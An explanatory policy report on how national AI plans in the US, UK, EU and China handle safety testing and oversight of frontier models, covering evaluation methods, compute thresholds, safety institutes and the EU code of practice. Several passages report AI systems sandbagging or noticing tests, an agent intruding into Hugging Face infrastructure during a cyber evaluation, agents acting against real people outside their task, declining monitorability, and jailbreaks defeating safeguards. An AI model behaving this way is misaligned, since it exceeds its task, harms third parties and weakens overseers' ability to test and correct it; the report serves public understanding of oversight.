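# How national AI action plans address safety evaluation and oversight of advanced systems

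## What national AI plans are and what oversight of advanced systems requires

A national AI action plan sets out a government's goals for artificial intelligence and the measures it intends to take. Most of the plan usually concerns growth, including research funding, data centres, chips, skills and AI in public services. Many plans also have a few paragraphs on how the state will test and supervise frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has thirty headings under three pillars. The heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" comes between those on interpretability research and faster adoption of AI in government.

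Oversight means the powers and routines a government uses to learn what advanced systems can do and to act on what it learns. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, divides this work into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A national plan can promise all three without giving anyone the power to carry them out.

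### Whom a plan binds, and how easily it comes undone

An action plan directs the government's own agencies, which may have to answer to the head of government if they ignore it. A company can usually ignore the plan without breaking the law. The next government can drop the plan by publishing another or by no longer mentioning it.

A statute is much harder to change. Once a legislature enacts it, only a later enactment can change it, unless a court strikes it down. A statute can also impose duties on companies and set penalties.

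American presidents also govern by executive order, a written directive that goes mostly to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), written for the US Congress, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the President or that Congress has delegated. An order stays in force after the President who issued it leaves office, but a successor can normally revoke it immediately and without consulting anyone. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to post a notice telling employees they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's order in 2009.

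Agencies write regulations under powers granted by statute, and regulations within those powers bind companies. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act sets the steps for making a rule, and an agency generally has to go through them again to repeal one. The European Union's AI Act is formally a "regulation" but functions as a statute. Agencies also publish guidelines on how they interpret the law. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

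Voluntary agreements bind only those who sign them, and often loosely. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre and part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the parties had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit new directives from the commerce secretary and the US plan. NIST mentions no penalty for a company that withdraws. Such agreements can be made and changed quickly, which is useful while testing methods are still developing, but a government that relies on them has access to the models only as long as the companies agree to give it.

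### How a safety evaluation works

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can or will do that could cause serious harm, and of how well its safeguards work. Testers choose a capability, most often carrying out cyberattacks, helping with biological or chemical weapons, or acting autonomously, such as by copying itself to other computers. They design tasks that stand in for the harmful act, run the model on them several times, and compare its score with a threshold.

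The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* illustrates the procedure. The company Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. The institute first gave it capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such challenges test one skill at a time, so the institute had also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

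Biology evaluations need other designs because evaluators don't want to test a model by having it help make a weapon. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, testers used more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which specialists with doctorates or similar experience score 38%. They also had models write laboratory protocols and graded them from 1 to 10, with any score below 5 meaning that an essential component was missing. Finally, they compared non-experts who used frontier models with a group that had only the internet. The non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus.

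The score is then compared with a chosen threshold, such as the human expert's score. Developers set other thresholds in their own safety frameworks, in the form "if the model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, then we add these protections". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision, before release, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

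Testers want access to the model both with and without its safeguards, which are the refusal training and filters that stop it from answering harmful requests. A tester who has only the finished product may see it refuse a request without learning whether it could have carried the request out. That ability matters because safeguards fail. The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much work to break as the other. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed for this reason.

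The case for access before release is more obvious. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can keep a copy and remove the protections. Even when a model stays on the developer's servers, fixing it after release disrupts everyone who has built on it. But testing before release also carries risk. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* reports that a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a cyber evaluation and got into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test.

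### What a passed test does not prove

If a model scores below the threshold, testers know only what they managed to get out of it under their conditions and with their budget. The budget matters a lot. Models work in tokens, chunks of text somewhat shorter than a word, and testers cap how many a model may spend on a task. In the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, frontier models capped at 2.5 million tokens could finish, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With a cap of 50 million, that rose to about 14 hours. No model completed "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens. The effect varies, and on a set of medical questions every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. But if a score is still rising when the test stops, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

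A model may also deliberately perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This possibility weakens any argument that a low score shows a missing ability. Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the awareness and stealth to work covertly against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that a model with those abilities would also have had the means, and a motive, to fail the tests. It is less clear how much models sandbag in practice. The UK AI Security Institute got models to sandbag by asking them to, but had seen no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. There is firmer evidence that models notice tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the testing company Apollo Research, which found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being evaluated so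 often that Apollo's results were not reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

Tests can also miss failures that the testers did not anticipate. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". They attribute it to benchmarks that miss the skill they are meant to measure, the weak link between scores and behaviour in use, and the number of ways a system can fail. In one case they cite, researchers bypassed a model's safety training by phrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

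The same caution applies to a failed test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that having an ability is different from tending to use it. Gaps in testing also create uncertainty without proving a hidden danger. The simulated network that Mythos Preview took over had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for tripping an alarm, so the UK AI Security Institute would not say whether it could attack a well-defended system.

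Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached nearly 100% on the longest tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's narrower cyber suite, so the suite could no longer measure the limits of their abilities. Harder tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder cyber benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

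### Seven questions to ask of a plan

A promise to "evaluate" advanced AI can commit a government to a great deal or to almost nothing. Seven questions help distinguish strong promises from weak ones, as two invented examples show. The partnership sentence is "evaluate frontier systems in partnership with developers", and the gate sentence is "no model above threshold X may be released until agency Y has tested it".

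| Question | Partnership sentence | Gate sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | "Frontier systems", with no definition | Every model above X |
| Who tests? | Unclear: government, developers or both | Agency Y |
| By what right of access? | The developer's consent | None stated, but a developer that refuses cannot release |
| When? | Open | Before release |
| With what consequence? | None | No release without a test |
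| Who sees the result? | Open | Open |
| With what money and deadline? | Open | Open |

The gate sentence is much better but still has a gap. It requires Agency Y to test the model but doesn't require the model to pass, so the developer could release it in full compliance even if Y found that it gives real help with a biological weapon. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a fuller "release gate", in which the regulator decides whether to authorise deployment and can demand more tests, more safeguards or further training if the results fall short. The gate sentence also doesn't entitle Y to a version without safeguards, so a developer might satisfy it by providing only the finished product.

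When a rule requires an advanced system to be tested before release, the testing body's funding and deadlines determine what the rule does in practice. If that body has only a handful of staff, either releases wait for months or the test becomes a formality. In Tech Policy Press, someone who helped assemble an evaluation team recalls that it had neither the funding nor the access to work inside and alongside the frontier laboratories.

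Whether the tester answers to anyone also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the objection that US Executive Order 14409 lets one authority both set the standard and verify it, with no outside party to catch errors. Accountability also depends on who sees the results. NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but a legislator cannot tell from that count what the tests found or whether anyone acted on them.

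Whether a sentence binds developers depends on both its wording and its legal form. In an action plan, the gate sentence binds no developer until a legislature or an agency with the necessary power turns it into law. The partnership sentence would not require developers to do anything even in a statute.

### Compute thresholds

Threshold X has to be something a regulator can check before anyone has tested the model. The usual choice is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. For a standard dense language model the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

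C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen as the token passes forward through the model, and about four more happen as training works backwards to correct the parameters.

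Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

A training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take about five weeks on 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that. This is twelve times the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and just over the 10^26 threshold at which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

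This model is only just over the American threshold, so a modest change in the estimate or the training run could put it under. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, which for this model means a count anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26. Training on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion would reduce the count to 9.6 × 10^25, below the threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and if this one used a tenth of them, the count would fall to about 1.2 × 10^25.

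Regulators also have to decide which computation counts as training. The Commission includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even samples that the developer discards. It excludes the computation used to train a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, so a small model can gain abilities from a large one without the large model's computation counting toward its total.

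The bigger weakness is that a model can improve after training has ended. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, US and British regimes and found that none attaches an obligation to inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. In its illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. The UK AI Security Institute has measured two gains of this kind, neither of which changes C. In its simulated attacks, using ten times as many tokens at run time brought gains of up to 59%, with no retraining and no special skill on the operator's part. In late 2024, better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and breaks its work into steps, added almost 40% to the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark.

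Most defenders of compute thresholds propose using them only to select models for closer evaluation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as an initial filter, and Ansari also keeps them as a pre-screen. The alternative is to define the covered models by what they can do, as the US government did in 2026 with a classified threshold for cyber capability. This addresses the actual concern more directly, but someone has to test a model to learn whether the rule applies to it.

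## Early strategies and the first safety institutes, 2017 to 2024

Governments began publishing national AI strategies several years before any of them had staff who could test an advanced model. China's 2017 plan, the 2020 US statute and the 2021 British strategy all address safety, but none of their safety provisions assigned a named body to test developers' models. The first bodies with that job appeared in November 2023.

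### Three early strategies

China's State Council issued its plan in July 2017. The English translation, DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), gives exact targets for industry, with a core AI sector worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The safety target for 2025 is the "formation of AI security assessment and control capabilities", and the plan gives no way to measure it. In a later, more detailed passage, the State Council promises systematic testing methods, a test platform that works across fields, security certification for AI products, and supervision from the design of an algorithm through to its use. It doesn't name anyone to run the platform or issue the certificates, though a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology was to carry out the plan as a whole. The passage also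 puts the effect on jobs first among the risks and treats the effect on social ethics as the longer-term concern.

The US Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021. The section on NIST in the U.S. Code requires some tasks ("shall") and permits others ("may"). NIST had to work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with a two-year deadline, and support standards for detecting bias in training data and applications. Work on safety, robustness, audits and benchmarks was optional, as were the testbeds Congress added in 2022 for researchers to study how AI systems fail or are compromised by attacks. The section gives NIST no right to examine a company's model. It authorises $64 million for 2021, rising to $93.7 million for 2025, but NIST receives the money only if Congress appropriates it.

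The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, is much more direct about extreme risk. Ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with broad human-level abilities whose aims conflict with ours. The measures they proposed were modest. The Office for AI, a policy unit, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks, including a review of the government's technical expertise. Officials would also consult the security services, the military and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophes. For more ordinary harms, the government relied on existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, and hoped that a private market in audits and certification would grow. It planned to address whether AI needed its own rules in a later white paper.

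### The White House commitments

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Michelle Donelan, then British technology secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The Biden administration's first major move on frontier models was to ask companies for commitments. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

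The first commitment was to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Companies would have both their own staff and outside experts test whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, helps with cyberattacks, can control physical systems or can copy itself. They also promised to protect unreleased weights against theft, to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, and to publish a report on each significant release, including its safety evaluations.

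Where these commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a model that only matched GPT-4 was not covered. According to Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. At the same time, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. This was an improvement, since a company some way behind the frontier can still build something dangerous.

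The commitments' obvious weakness was enforcement. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted on the day they were announced that nobody had specified who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

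*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how well the companies kept their commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies, including Apple, which had signed in July 2024, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

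A zero here means the researchers found no adequate public evidence; the company may still have acted. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because the company might have done the same work without them. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor what companies did or to tell the public about it.

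### Bletchley and the two institutes

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the attending countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks and opportunities of AI. On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group consisted of ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China had joined the Declaration but was not in this group.

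The governments in the group accepted an "increasing role" in ensuring that outside evaluators assess frontier models before and after deployment. They also planned to invest in their own testing capability and to share results where they could do so safely. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies alone to decide whether their models were safe. That was a fair description of the intention, but each government would act "in accordance with their locally applicable legal frameworks", and no law in Britain or the United States entitled officials to test a model before release. The governments would therefore depend on the companies' agreement to collaborate.

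Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same day. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes how it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that had spent four months learning to evaluate frontier models inside government, and kept the same chair, Ian Hogarth. The institute also got priority access to a new national supercomputing network, which mattered because running large models is expensive.

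Its founding paper makes a reasonable case for a state tester. The companies that made the most advanced systems did most of the evaluations themselves, there was no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge that only governments hold, for instance about weapons. The institute would begin with four areas: capabilities useful to criminals and weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and abilities such as deception and self-replication that might lead to loss of control.

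The paper also states that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions. It would rely on information provided voluntarily. There is a good argument for this arrangement at a time when evaluation was immature, because a certificate based on weak tests could give false reassurance, and companies may be more open with a research partner than with an inspector. The drawback is that if the institute found a serious problem, it could only try to persuade the company to fix it. By the end of its first year, the institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, had built its first suites of tests.

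A day earlier, on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris, who was in Britain for the summit, had announced a US AI Safety Institute. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the Department of Commerce would set it up inside NIST, and it would turn NIST's voluntary risk framework into guidelines, tools and benchmarks. Congress had allowed NIST to work on AI safety in 2020, but it had not created the institute. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) mentions a 2024 bill that would have authorised a similar centre. The bill passed the committee but went no further, so a commerce secretary could restructure the institute without going back to Congress.

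### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. Its provisions on frontier models mostly assigned work to agencies. For example, NIST had 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines, and the Department of Energy had the same time to plan its own testing tools, including tools to check whether a model's outputs could create nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Section 4.2 also placed requirements on companies.

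Biden's legal basis for binding companies was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The stated purpose was to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" (Federal Register, 2023). This treats safety as a question of supply. If the armed forces and critical infrastructure will rely on AI, the government has an interest in knowing whether it works and whether anyone can steal it.

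The order required the commerce secretary to impose the reporting duty within 90 days. It covered companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", roughly general-purpose models powerful enough to pose serious security risks. The secretary was to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until those conditions were defined, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

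Owners of large computing clusters also had to report where they were and how much power they had. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. The two thresholds fit together:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

A cluster just at the threshold, running at a more realistic 40% of its theoretical maximum, would need about a month to train a model just at the model threshold. The government would therefore hear about both the model and the machines that could produce it.

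Developers had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they secured the weights, and the results of red-team tests, along with any measures taken in response. Until NIST's guidelines were ready, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

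Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of safety tests but did not itself require them to run any, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon would have had no result to send. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris said that developers would have to submit the results of safety testing for review. Her summary was accurate, but it could easily be read as saying that the tests themselves were required.

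From the reports required under section 4.2, officials could learn of a large training run while it was still being planned, which the voluntary commitments did not guarantee. They could also compare different developers' findings and notice poor security around model weights. This information could help the government prepare for a new capability or ask Congress for a law. But section 4.2 gave the commerce secretary no power to approve a model, delay its release or demand changes to it. It did not entitle officials to the model itself, so they could read a company's test results but not repeat the tests. It also did not require anyone to publish the reports.

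Another part of section 4.2 covered foreign customers of American cloud companies and relied on emergency economic powers instead. Biden told the commerce secretary to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The default threshold was again 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the size described above.

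### The 2024 agreements and the end of the order

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would also do research with the companies on evaluating and reducing risks, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The agreements gave the institute the direct access that the executive order had not, but only with the companies' consent.

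The two institutes soon worked together to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. Each ran its own tests and compared the model with others already available. Both found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, usually defeated the safeguards in the version they tested. They published their findings in November, after the model's release. The exercise showed that two governments could test a commercial model before release and publicly report a weakness, but Anthropic remained free to release the model whatever the institutes found.

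President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. A note to the US Code, reproduced by CustomsMobile, records the revocation as section 2(ggg) in the long list in Executive Order 14148. The revocation ended the order's reporting requirement but did not affect the companies' 2023 commitments, which had never depended on the order. The institute stayed open and was renamed in June 2025. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review immediately all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to write an AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

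## The British and European plans of early 2025

Britain published its AI action plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump revoked Biden's order, and the European Commission published one for the EU on 9 April. Both plans are mostly about growth, with long passages on data centres, data and skills but only short ones on safety. Britain had a well-staffed testing institute but no law on frontier models. The EU had such a law and was still building up the office that would enforce it.

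### Two recommendations out of fifty

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, commissioned the British plan from Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit. Clifford made 50 recommendations in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Eight come under a heading on regulation, safety and assurance, but only two of those, numbers 23 and 29, are mainly about safety. Clifford thought investing too little in AI was much riskier than investing too much.

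Recommendation 23 was to "continue to support and grow the AI Safety Institute", including its work on evaluating models. Clifford also wanted the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models. He wrote that any regulation should preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" the institute had built. This condition is sensible, but he didn't explain how to meet it.

Recommendation 29 concerned assurance, which means checking that an AI system does what its seller claims. Clifford proposed larger research grants through the institute, as well as government-backed tools to test whether systems "perform as claimed and work as intended".

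Four more recommendations under the heading were about existing regulators. Clifford wanted the government to fund their AI expertise, guide them towards "enabling safe AI innovation", and have them set up sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes under relaxed rules. Regulators would also have to publish a yearly account of how they had enabled innovation and growth. If these measures failed, he suggested considering a central body with statutory powers to license AI products that would otherwise break a sector's rules. He proposed no comparable power to inspect a frontier model or stop its release. The other two recommendations were about copyright and the future of the Alan Turing Institute, a research body.

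The UK government's companion paper, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), was published the same day and responds to each recommendation in a table. On recommendation 23, ministers went further than Clifford. They promised to consult on legislation to protect the country from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models, and intended to make the institute a statutory body. The delivery date was spring 2025. Statutory status would have made the institute harder for ministers to abolish, but would not by itself have given it a right to access anyone's model.

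Ministers promised less on regulators than Clifford had asked for. He wanted the government to "require" every regulator to report on innovation each year, but ministers agreed to "request" reports only from regulators with significant AI activities. He also asked for a commitment to fund regulators' AI expertise, and ministers agreed to find out what the regulators needed.

### The institute since 2025

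In February 2025 Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test frontier models.

The institute also grew. According to the government's January 2026 progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026), it had received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, employed more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models. A new government recruiting team, with staff from companies including Google DeepMind, had helped it hire people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The government set aside more money for other priorities in the plan, including up to £500 million for a unit that invests in British AI companies and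 £2 billion for public computing. It also created an £11 million fund for the assurance market, with the first applications due in spring 2026.

The AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, with the developers' agreement. It has compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous cyber ability, the government may have less than half a year to prepare before a similar ability is available to anyone with enough computing power, regardless of what it has agreed with the few leading companies it supervises.

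Companies increasingly use released AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and often have another model monitor the agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published in December 2026, reports from the AI Security Institute's pre-deployment tests that many of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), links the result to incidents in which agents did things their developers had not intended. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors have less to read.

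One of those incidents happened during a cyber evaluation at the institute itself, where testers had given agents internet access to mimic a real attacker's tools. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute reported this in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. It could resume most of its work around 1 October.

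The institute dealt with this fairly openly, but a testing body that handles dangerous abilities can itself cause harm, and nobody outside it had a clear duty to check its precautions. Britain also depends heavily on this one organisation. During the pause, while the institute was repairing its security, the government had no comparable team to run the riskiest tests.

### The missing bill

The promised bill did not appear in spring 2025. In its January 2026 progress report, the government announced that it had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions, but it did not mention the bill or the statutory body. Ministers had added both to Clifford's recommendation, so the government could keep completing actions without delivering either.

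The government returned to the question in autumn 2026, after the summer's incidents, but was still divided. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, on 12 October, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own systems. In the same statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and a review of how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, could cover threats from AI.

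According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), officials would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and at whether the bill could protect hospitals and utilities from systems that escape human control. Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but he had no legal power to make them comply. On the same day, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), where it said it did not wish to "mandate requirements for frontier developers". It would instead help the industry develop good practice, which might later become formal standards.

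A week later the government did ask for a legal power. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill, to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, and a consultation would follow.

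Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is more alarmed. On her reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could come under the bill indirectly, as a critical supplier to an energy company or data centre that uses its model. Smith accepts that the risks are real, but she objects that the government added such a broad clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament about a day to examine it.

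Her complaint about procedure is strong. Ministers promised in January 2025 to consult on a bill about the most powerful models, and 21 months later they added an AI clause to a bill on another subject. The clause also fits the problem imperfectly. A power that depends on a model's use in essential services would do little about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that its developer is still using only internally.

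*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's work as "invaluable" but finds that Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

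The committee lists ten gaps. Several concern powers that a regulator would normally have: to access models, verify companies' safety claims, require safety evidence before release, receive reports of incidents and halt a deployment. Others concern what happens inside the companies, including how they contain models in training and how the law protects whistleblowers. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, clearer liability, and a definition of which risks are acceptable. That last gap may be the hardest to fill, because even a regulator with all these powers would need to know when to use them.

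### The European plan and the statute behind it

The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan promised up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Its main new regulatory measure was a service desk to help companies comply with the AI Act. The Commission also invited companies to report where they found the Act hard to apply.

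The plan could leave out evaluation because the AI Act already covered it. The Act had been in force since August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

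The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those so capable or widely used that their failures could do serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results and number of users, and can change the threshold as technology advances. The power to designate models below the threshold partly addresses the objection that computation is a poor measure of danger, but only if the Commission identifies capable models that used little of it.

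The developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack

Unlike Biden's order, the AI Act requires companies to run tests, but it does not require the AI Office to run any itself or to approve a model before release.

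### The code of practice

A company can't tell from a duty as general as "assess and reduce the risks" what it must do to comply. The Commission therefore had independent experts draft a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security that applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework that sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches them. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each model, it gives the AI Office a report on its evaluations and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable, normally by the time it releases the model. It must usually also bring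 in independent outside evaluators unless, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report. A company has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

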